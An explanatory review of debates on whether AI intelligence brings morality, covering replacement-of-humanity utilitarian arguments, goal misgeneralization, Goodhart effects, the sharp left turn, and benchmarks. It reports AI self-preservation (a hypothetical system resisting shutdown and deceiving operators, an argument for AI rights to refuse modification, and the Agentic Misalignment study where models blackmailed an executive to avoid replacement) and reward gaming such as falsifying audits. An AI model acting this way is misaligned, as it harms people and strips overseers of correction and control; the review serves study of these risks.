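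Johnson and his coauthors give several reasons to expect machines with wise metacognition to be safer. A system that knew how likely it was to be wrong could be most careful where the risk was greatest, and one that understood its own abilities could anticipate its failures. Developers also can't write down every unspoken condition on a goal, so the system must fill the gaps with common sense. When several norms might apply and an action would violate one of them, the system could lean toward doing nothing. People with wiser metacognition also tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good.

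These are good reasons to expect fewer blunders but weaker reasons to expect kindness, because people who reflect well usually have human sympathies, and an AI may not. A poisoner who knows the limits of her chemistry, asks a pharmacist about doses and imagines how the police might catch her has excellent metacognition, but she still intends to kill. Johnson and colleagues say only that wise AI would "perhaps" share the concern for others found in wise people, and they leave open whether someone could use it maliciously.

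Some psychologists would say that the poisoner isn't wise. Johnson and his coauthors review one theory that defines wisdom as using knowledge for the common good and another that includes moral grounding. Other theories they review describe it mainly as a set of reasoning skills, such as intellectual humility and seeking out other viewpoints. If wisdom includes caring about others, a wise machine will care about others by definition, but giving a machine only the reasoning skills won't make it wise.

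### Whether wisdom brings benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead to good behavior. A system might help people because it gets something in return, form a lasting habit of benevolence, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for them.

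The AI researcher Mark Waser replied that wisdom, unlike intelligence, implies benevolence. He thought Fox and Shulman had treated intelligence as separate from the choice of goals, so an intelligent system with an evil goal would do evil. He defined wisdom as choosing to satisfy as many goals as possible. Because conflict wastes effort and blocks goals, he argued, a wise system would cooperate, and greater intelligence would make it better at cooperating.

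Waser's argument depends on whose goals the system is trying to satisfy. If the system pursues its own goals, cooperating with people is wise only while it serves those goals, and a system far more powerful than people may not need them. If wisdom means satisfying everyone's goals, Waser's definition already includes benevolence, and developers still have to find out how to make a system wise in that sense.

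Myers and Everett write in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that Waser also relied on a principle of consistency. Every agent needs some freedom and security to act at all. If it claims these as rights because it is an agent, it must grant them to all other agents or contradict itself. But an agent can want freedom without claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and defends it, but she doesn't contradict herself by taking her opponent's.

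*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two coauthors, lists three assumptions behind the idea that smarter AI will be more moral: that it would discover moral truths, that it would act on them, and that this would benefit people. Hendrycks and his coauthors think some of these may be correct but that it would be unwise to bet humanity's future on all of them. The third assumption matters most for a system that is both wise and sincere, because acting sincerely on its morality would protect people only if that morality called for protecting them.

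### A calculation that ends in replacement

Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine an AI that wants to maximize the wellbeing of all life. This might seem good for people at first, but the AI might later decide that people take a lot of resources to support, and that it could replace them with AIs that experience wellbeing more efficiently.

In an example with invented numbers, a person has 1 unit of wellbeing a year, and the energy and materials that support that person could instead run 100 digital minds with 2 units each. Replacing the person would add 199 units a year. Even if the killing also caused fear and grief that reduced wellbeing by 1,000 units, the replacements would make up for this in about five years. A system that cares only about total wellbeing would therefore choose to replace the person, and the same calculation applies to everyone else.

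The calculation involves no malice and its arithmetic is correct, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. They could argue that people have a right not to be killed, however large the benefit to others, or that creating happy beings doesn't make up for killing existing ones, since nobody suffers by never having existed. Maximizing average wellbeing instead of the total doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the average rises from 1 unit to 2. Philosophers disagree about all of these views, and nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence would adopt one that protects people.

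The calculation also assumes that digital minds can feel. Even if the system assigns this only a 1 percent chance, the expected wellbeing from replacement is 0.01 × 200, or 2 units a year, twice what the person has. A simple maximizer that applied this reasoning to all people and animals would go ahead with a plan that, by its own estimate, had a 99 percent chance of ending all wellbeing on Earth.

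A wiser system would wait if it could find out within a century whether digital minds feel anything. Waiting would be the better choice even by its own utilitarian standards, because it would use up very little of a future that might last millions of years and would avoid a terrible gamble. But if the system then learned that digital minds do feel, it would have no further reason to delay.

Other moral codes might not protect people much better. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that an AI whose code forbade killing might still do nothing for human happiness. An AI that tried to help the worst-off might not count humans among those it should help, just as many people exclude livestock. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a superintelligence able to take every perspective would not be especially friendly to humans. He doubts that a benevolent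 one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form. His wording allows for changing people instead of killing them, though many would object to that too.

Some people would accept humans being replaced by smarter AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the ethical objections to worrying about AI. But the utilitarian case for replacement depends on how much the replacements enjoy their lives, and greater intelligence alone is no evidence of that.

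### Human morality and moral truth

Most people would call the replacement plan monstrous, which shows that it violates human morality. It doesn't show that the plan violates moral truth.

An AI that violates its makers' moral norms may still be acting rightly. Suppose that slave owners in the American South had built an AI in 1850 and trained it to follow their norms. It would have helped to catch people who escaped. If it had hidden them instead, its owners would have called it defective, but most people today would say that it had acted rightly. Values have changed so much, even in recent history, that Johnson and colleagues warn against aligning AI to current ones, because this could stall further progress. Future generations may condemn something that nearly everyone accepts now, such as the way farms treat animals.

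An AI may therefore be right to break human norms, and may do great wrong by following them. However, rejecting common moral views has often made things worse. In the early twentieth century, many educated people supported eugenics, believing that they were ahead of their time and that science had made ordinary scruples about who should have children obsolete. American states forcibly sterilized people whom officials judged unfit.

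Enslaved people had opposed slavery all along, so abolition also had the support of those it affected most. Replacement would affect people who object to it, for the benefit of minds that don't exist yet. This difference doesn't settle the matter, since animals can't argue for better treatment either, but it is a reason to demand a much stronger case for replacement.

### Recognizing better moral judgment

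Johnson and colleagues ask how humans would know if AI became wiser than they are, and leave the question open. In the test of wisdom they propose, people, or models whose scores agree with people's, would rate an AI's reasoning about detailed social dilemmas. These raters can recognize reasoning that resembles a wise person's, but if the AI were wiser than they are, they might mark its best answers as mistakes.

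In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes three conditions for saying that an AI has its own ethics. The AI must derive the moral principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models fall short because they don't derive their own principles.

Lu compares this to the difference between two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers attributed the win to its enormous search and the rules its designers had supplied. When AlphaGo beat top Go players, professionals began to study and adopt its moves, and it became natural to say that the program had insight. He suggests that a moral AI might also develop principles that people could learn from.

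Winning a game of Go can show that a strange move was good, but ethics has no agreed test of this kind. An AI could meet all three of Lu's conditions and still be wrong about morality, because the conditions concern whether an ethics is the AI's own. A person can also reason independently, act sincerely, correct inconsistencies and end up with terrible principles.

A shocking conclusion should also raise doubts about the system that reached it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten advanced systems reason soundly about ethics and reach shocking conclusions on 1 percent of moral questions, while the faulty tenth do so on 20 percent. When a randomly chosen system reaches a shocking conclusion, there is only about a 31 percent chance that the system is sound (0.009 / 0.029). In that case, people could generally trust such systems and still be right to distrust their shocking conclusions.

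People would also have to rule out rationalization. A system seeking more computers for some other reason might argue that digital minds deserve them. Its operators could ask whether it would accept the same argument when it stood to lose, for example by giving way to a more efficient mind. But a clever system indifferent to morality could predict which answer would reassure them. People are biased judges too, because they benefit from rejecting arguments that they should give something up, as slave owners did.

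The safest response probably depends on whether people could undo a mistake. If an AI argued that farms should stop confining animals, people could examine its reasons, try the change for a few years and reverse it if it went badly, but nobody could reverse the replacement of humanity. Johnson and his coauthors say that tests can't fully establish whether a system is wise before it acts in the world, so society should introduce such systems slowly. A jump in capability could leave little time for a slow introduction.

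### A contract with systems that disagree

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that if objective moral truths exist and an AI discovered that they contradicted its designers' list of values, it would have a duty to disobey. She expects that trying to control such systems through threats or forced retraining would teach them to hide their disagreement.

She proposes a social contract instead, under which people and AI systems would cooperate as rational agents for mutual benefit. She thinks agents who need one another tend to develop similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. But a superintelligence that could rewrite itself might delete any such norms it had acquired and stop needing people.

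Sekatskaya answers that an AI that truly identified with human-friendly values would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill" that removed them, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. She thinks this could happen only if AI systems had legal rights, including protection from people who wanted to modify them without their consent.

But a cruel system would have the same reason to refuse a pill that made it kind. If it gained the right to refuse modification while its values were bad, people would have given up an important way to correct those values.

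It is also unclear what would make a superintelligence keep its side of the bargain. Sekatskaya argues that people can't permanently control a system that is faster and more intelligent than they are, and for the same reason they would struggle to enforce a contract against it. Sincere commitment by the AI could replace enforcement, but then everyone's safety would depend on the AI's values. A contract looks more useful with systems whose power is closer to people's, because a fair bargain might remove some of those systems' reasons to deceive. A contract would offer little protection against a sincere utilitarian AI willing to break a promise for a large enough gain in wellbeing.

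### What people assume about intelligent machines

Many people may not look hard for evidence that an intelligent system is moral. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies testing whether people infer morality from intelligence. They report a total of 3,895 participants, mostly British, though the sample sizes they list for the individual studies add up to 3,913.

In the five main studies, participants read about either a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some studies, experts were said to have rated the AI or the man as extremely high or very low in intelligence. In others, the intelligence started very low and then rose dramatically because of a breakthrough in machine learning or, for Tom, a pill. Participants rated such things as how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected OmegaAI or Tom to be. Greater intelligence consistently led them to expect greater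 morality.

This would be reasonable if participants meant only that an intelligent machine understands moral norms better. Three of the studies therefore separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments) from moral motivation (avoiding harm, helping others and being fair). Participants also read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals.

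In one of these studies, with 362 people, the boost in intelligence raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom barely changed. In another study, the researchers asked 365 people directly what the boost would change, and participants again expected it to increase moral motivation. On average, participants made the inference that premise 3 of the argument is a warning against, even though the definition of intelligence they had read gave them no reason to.

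Participants were less consistent about danger. In the study of 365 people, they expected extra intelligence to make the AI more dangerous. In the study of 362, they rated it very slightly less dangerous afterwards, though the evidence was weak. Two other main studies found no effect of intelligence on perceived danger. People can apparently expect a smarter AI to be more trustworthy and still worry about what it could do.

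The studies measured opinions about short descriptions of imaginary systems, and people might respond differently to a system they had used. In the studies with a boost, the starting point may also have exaggerated the effect, because someone may doubt that an AI of very low intelligence could be fair or considerate, and so give it a higher score once it can think.

The assumption can be a reasonable guide. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute largely to developers' safety training. If people credit the models' intelligence instead, they may see less need to demand that training, and their assumption could become less accurate as models improve.

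## How a jump could undo trained values

Current models behave decently mostly because developers trained them to, and developers could check that training only on the systems they had. A jump in capability could make the training fail without anyone intending it. A much more capable system would meet situations its training never covered, and it would be better at exploiting mistakes in how its developers scored it. The developers would also have no slightly weaker version to learn from.

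### Goals that fit only the training conditions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at getting it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

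The agent could still play the game, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals earned the full reward in training, so the reward didn't favor the intended one. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines as keeping the abilities needed for the intended goal while consistently pursuing a different one.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with incompetence in unfamiliar conditions. A delivery robot that falls on an unfamiliar staircase is incompetent, while one that climbs the stairs and delivers the parcel to the wrong flat has the wrong goal. Better abilities would help the first robot but could make the second kind of failure worse, since a system that plans better toward the wrong goal is more likely to reach it.

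Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove from the training levels. In another game, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they instead placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

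A jump in capability could break many such coincidences at once, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. Suppose developers reward an accounting system whenever its books pass an audit. While it can't alter the audit records, keeping honest books may be the only reliable way to pass. Once it can alter them, it can pass without keeping honest books, and the developers find out whether it had learned to pursue honesty or just passing the audit.

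CoinRun is only partial evidence for this. The researchers changed the game rather than the agent's ability, and a small network that runs right may not have a goal in the sense that a planner does. The experiment shows that abilities can carry over to new conditions when the intended goal doesn't, but not how often that would happen with a language model trained on a lot of text about what people want.

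### Stronger optimization of a flawed score

Developers often train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How badly it fails depends on its errors. Suppose that

proxy score = true value + error

and that someone looks through many options for one with a high score. If value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve), they are mathematically interchangeable. Each must therefore contribute half of any given score on average. An option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. The score promises twice what it delivers, but searching harder still brings better results.

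The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The last column of this table shows the result when the error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example.

| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
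| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference. Normal distributions fall off so fast that among options at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1 percent are at least five above. A very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, one enormous error is more likely than two fairly large contributions, so nearly every option that scores 20 is an ordinary option with a huge error.

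Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for a standard way of training language models. Developers fit a reward model to human ratings, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely changing its behavior and without becoming more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the model's true usefulness, relaxing the penalty keeps making it more useful. The researchers examined two public reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the researchers warn that future sources of reward may be different.

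The simple formula understates the danger by assuming independent errors, which can at worst make the search useless, leaving the chosen option no better than average. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since everyone started there. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but a system told to maximize smiling faces might fill the world with lifelike dummies. Smiles would then stop indicating happiness exactly where the score was highest.

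Light-tailed errors also offer little protection when they depend on an option's true value. Another comment describes a measure that is noisy for options with values between −1 and 1 and perfectly accurate for all others. Nearly all of the very highest scores would belong to options in the noisy range that had lucky errors. The expected value of the chosen option would therefore never exceed 1, however hard anyone searched, even though this measure seems better than one that is noisy everywhere.

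In the reward-model experiments described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold-standard" model replaced the human judges so that researchers could measure the true score as well as the proxy. As training moved a model further from its starting point, the true score rose at a slowing rate and then fell, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Other researchers have found the same curve in training methods that don't use a separate reward model.

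If there is a best amount of optimization, a jump could overshoot it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a version of this for objectives that score only outcomes and never change. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any such objective causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe in their model. For example, a coding agent that acts at random on a power company's software would struggle to get even one change accepted, so only a very competent agent could do serious damage. Limiting capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

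The proof covers a system that fully maximizes a fixed objective, and real developers can change an objective when they notice trouble. A trained model may also not pursue a high score at all once training ends. But the result shows that the same objective can be useful at one level of capability and disastrous at another, so good behavior at moderate capability is weak evidence of good behavior at much greater capability.

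### Losing the chance to repair

People usually make technology safe by using it, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A jump would shorten this process even if it didn't change the system's goals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress consists of ten small steps and that a safety correction has a 95 percent chance of surviving each one. The chance that it survives all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, whether the steps take ten years or happen overnight. But developers who take the steps one at a time can test the correction after each step and repair it if it has failed. After a jump, there is about a 40 percent chance that the correction has failed, and developers would discover the failure in a system ten steps more capable than any they have handled.

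Small steps help only if people can see a failure and survive it, and if someone is willing to stop and repair the system. People might not see the failure, because a system that conceals its faults could pass every test along the way.

### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives the best-known account of how these effects could combine. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some team eventually to build a system that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive skills. He calls this change a "sharp left turn". He predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to these new fields but the good behavior its developers trained into it will not. He thinks self-improvement could cause the turn but isn't necessary for it.

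He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems to follow instructions, to let operators remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then a system takes the left turn, an abrupt jump in capability. It keeps the habits of accurate thinking it learned in training, but it no longer accepts being shut down, and it deceives its operators if that helps.

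Soares thinks learning to think accurately differs from learning the developers' goals because accurate thinking is useful everywhere. A system can learn roughly the same accurate thinking from many different tasks. No comparable pressure leads it to adopt its developers' goals, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and hunger and sexual desire spread because they led to surviving children. People eventually became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, but they still ate and had sex for pleasure rather than for the sake of their genes, and they invented contraception so they could have sex without having children.

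In this analogy, intelligence let people get what they already wanted without the reproduction that selection had been rewarding. If AI follows the same pattern, a jump would reveal that training had never instilled the intended values, rather than destroy values that were there. An optimist might object that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, whereas language models have an extensive concept of morality. Soares would answer that biologists understand fitness and still use contraception.

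The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that doubters may stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. Models have become far more capable since 2022 without any change as drastic as he describes. This is some evidence against him, though he could say they haven't yet reached the relevant level.

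### Whether evolution is a good guide

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in capability had a specific cause that doesn't apply to AI. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Pope says that for most of evolutionary history, death wiped out everything an animal had learned, and only slight genetic changes reached the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

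AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, so Pope sees no huge amount of unused learning for a new system to draw on. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should worry about fires, but they can learn nothing about them from that company's explosions.

He also denies that contraception shows trained values failing in a new environment. He argues that each person learns afresh from their own rewards, so someone who grows up with contraception has had different training from a prehistoric person and is not the same trained system in a new place. Developers can also correct what an AI system is learning, which evolution never did for people.

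His explanation of the leap is contested. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that ignoring every precedent whose mechanism people understand and don't find in AI would rule out nearly all arguments from precedent. A commenter pointed out that humans leaped ahead again when they took up farming, long after they had culture, which suggests a more general cause. Chimpanzees and songbirds also learn from their elders, so what an animal had learned wasn't always lost when it died.

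Pope is more persuasive about values than about the leap. Evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in so many ways that it is weak evidence about how likely a left turn is. But the worry doesn't depend on evolution. Langosco's team used ordinary training with the correct reward and still got an agent with the wrong goal.

The argument depends on whether people can keep supervising a system while it gains new abilities. Pope thinks a rapid advance could come from AI doing AI research or from AI seeking out its own training data, and he expects most safety techniques to survive either one. He lists eight such techniques and eleven recent technical advances, including more efficient training methods, and doesn't expect any of these advances to conflict disastrously with any of the techniques. But he considers AI that refines its own training data the riskier route, since feedback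 loops could carry it away from human values. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI will have and how closely people will supervise it. The review covers the case that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

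Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that researchers mostly can't tell what a modern AI's parameters do. If a model threatens a journalist, its developers can't find a faulty line of code and correct it.

In the book's account, training also favors systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better on many measures. But developers can't choose those goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals will match human values. In their view, it would seek resources that people need, and people would lose the conflict as surely as they lose at chess to the program Stockfish. People can't predict how they would lose, just as they can't predict Stockfish's winning moves without playing as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares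 call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, though they might allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it lacked an evidence-based scientific case. In Asterisk Magazine, Clara Collier found it less coherent than the authors' earlier work and complained that its premises weren't fully explained. Ian Leslie of The Observer wasn't convinced that superintelligence was imminent or that it would probably end humanity. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought the situation was worrying, but not nearly as much as the book suggests.

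The chess comparison supports the claim that people would lose a contest with something far more capable than they are, but it doesn't show that such a contest will happen or that a superintelligence will start with enough resources to win. "Vanishingly unlikely" is also a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. Experiments such as CoinRun show that training can produce unintended goals, but also that small changes can make this happen much less often. Opposing the construction of superintelligence doesn't require such confidence, however. Even a one-in-five chance of bad goals would be a strong reason not to try yet if people had only one attempt.

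### Whether weaker systems give warning

People who expect continuous progress reply to Soares that if capability rises gradually, weaker systems will show the same faults first, while they are too weak to do much harm. Developers can then correct the faults and apply the corrections to later systems. This works only if the faults appear early enough and the corrections still work on stronger systems.

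Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the first requirement in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different sizes on nine flawed scores. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

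Five of the nine flawed scores led to worse true performance, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. Anyone who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen no fault to correct, so faults can appear abruptly even when developers increase size step by step. However, the remaining four scores caused no such decline, and the highway fault is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, by rewarding short journeys instead of speed. The danger is that the system can do harm when the fault first appears.

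*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports more encouraging results. True performance declined along smooth curves that researchers could predict. Larger language models also reached their best true score at about the same distance from their starting point as smaller ones did, which suggests that developers could find the best stopping point on a small model and use it for a larger one. But adding a penalty for moving too far, another common correction, didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance.

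Pope predicts that safety techniques will survive technical advances, based on how the techniques work rather than on an experiment. He says researchers should measure how much advances interfere with the techniques, and suggests picking one of each at random and testing them together. Such tests would be useful, but they would cover only the modest differences between existing systems, because nobody can test a safety technique on a system far more capable than any that exists.

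The gradualist answer therefore works best for faults that are visible, appear while a system is still weak, and have causes developers understand well enough to remove. It works poorly if the correction only hides the fault. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, it may stop lying, or it may learn which lies they catch. Both kinds of model would pass the same tests, but the second could lie more once it became much better at predicting what its developers could detect.

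### What a jump adds to the risk

A jump in capability mainly raises the chance that nobody corrects bad goals in time. It may also make bad goals more likely, by breaking coincidences that held during training and by pushing the optimization of a proxy past the point where it is useful. This second effect is less certain, because a slow rise to the same capability would eventually create most of the same new situations and the same pressure on the proxy.

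A jump does not give a system a bad goal if training really did instill a good one. A system that cares about people for their own sake has no obvious reason to stop when it becomes better at physics. The jump is dangerous because developers may not know whether training instilled a good goal, and they would find out only after losing the ability to act on the answer. A pause before deployment could give them some time to check, provided the system stayed contained and they knew what to look for.

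### Losing control without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI capability advances smoothly and no AI seizes power.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need people to make things and to buy them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in all these roles, that dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case in states funded by oil.

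Each step could look sensible, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army fears its neighbors. Trying to fix one problem may make another worse. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job, for example, people rely on the state for their income when it no longer depends on them. People might stay rich for a long time while losing influence over decisions, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

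In this scenario, every AI system could do what its owner asked, without bad goals in the usual sense, while the overall result drifted away from what people want. This could therefore happen whether or not intelligence brings morality, and solving goal misgeneralization wouldn't prevent it. This possibility also means that evidence against a jump is not evidence that AI is safe.

*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and people as bystanders, and that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains the process. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organize and fight over it, so society would be unlikely to slide toward disaster without serious conflict.

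Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and argued that companies and states would use their growing power to resist, while AI surveillance could make protest less effective. Still, Jedlička is right that a slow process gives opponents many chances to interrupt it, and losing one political fight wouldn't always mean losing the next. Their success would depend on how early they acted, because strikes and tax revolts work only while someone still needs their labor and taxes.

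He also thinks the abrupt change might come from society rather than AI. If people came to believe superintelligence was close, they might react suddenly even while the technology advanced smoothly, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. He calls this a "social singularity". It could halt AI development or start a conflict in which governments had little patience for testing whether a system's values would last.

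## How capable models behave when a task conflicts with morality

If intelligence brought morality with it, the models that reason best would also behave best. Researchers can test this by comparing language models, which vary widely in ability. They have to test reasoning and conduct separately, because a model can describe a norm accurately and then break it.

### Moral reasoning

People have rated language models' moral reasoning highly for some time. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without being told which were which. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness.

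*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public on 12 short moral stories from published datasets. Almost 600 assessors compared the answers in pairs on five skills, such as picking out the morally important facts and giving each a sensible weight. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five. The researchers then prepared 12 new stories that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models were worse than the public at finding what mattered, and none was significantly better.

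The differences were modest. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would beat the human answer at finding the important facts about 58 percent of the time in the published stories, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do so about 41 percent of the time in the new ones. They had picked the best of several human answers to each story, so typical people might have done worse. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, but the assessors were members of the public and may have missed what the philosophers added.

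*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, tests moral reasoning in more detail. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. For example, a good analysis of a dilemma about an AI counselor should consider the counselor's obligations to the patients who will rely on it. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and another AI model judges whether an answer meets it. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. The table gives scores for the models' thinking traces, the text they produce before a final answer. The last column adjusts for length.

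| Model | Score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 13.3 |

The largest model did not get the best unadjusted score in any of the five model families. Scores also had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). These results are evidence against the idea that moral reasoning automatically improves with other kinds of reasoning, but the scoring method weakens that evidence. A longer reasoning trace has more chances to meet a criterion, and when scores were adjusted for length, the largest model led in four of the five families. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers could usually see only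 a summary of the trace.

The models satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. (These averages come from the published table, and the paper's text gives slightly lower ones.) Experts who tried to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas also averaged only 53 to 55 out of 100, about the same as the models' overall average.

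Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates models because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. They asked models to write the criteria instead, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 percent. Even a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81 percent. A long list is likely to include more of the right points, and listing considerations is easier than weighing them. But the result suggests that even weak models can identify most of what people consider morally relevant. If so, a future system's bad behavior probably won't result from a lack of information about moral norms.

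### Knowing that blackmail is wrong

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair, though nobody told the model to use this information.

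Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

More capable models did not consistently behave worse. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers adapted it. In the adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic suggested that OpenAI's safety training, which teaches models to reason about written rules before they answer, might explain the low rates. If so, how developers train a model matters more than how well it reasons.

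The scenario was contrived. It supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left few other ways to prevent the replacement. A model trained on many thrillers might simply continue the story. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. The rates therefore don't measure how often an office assistant will blackmail its employer.

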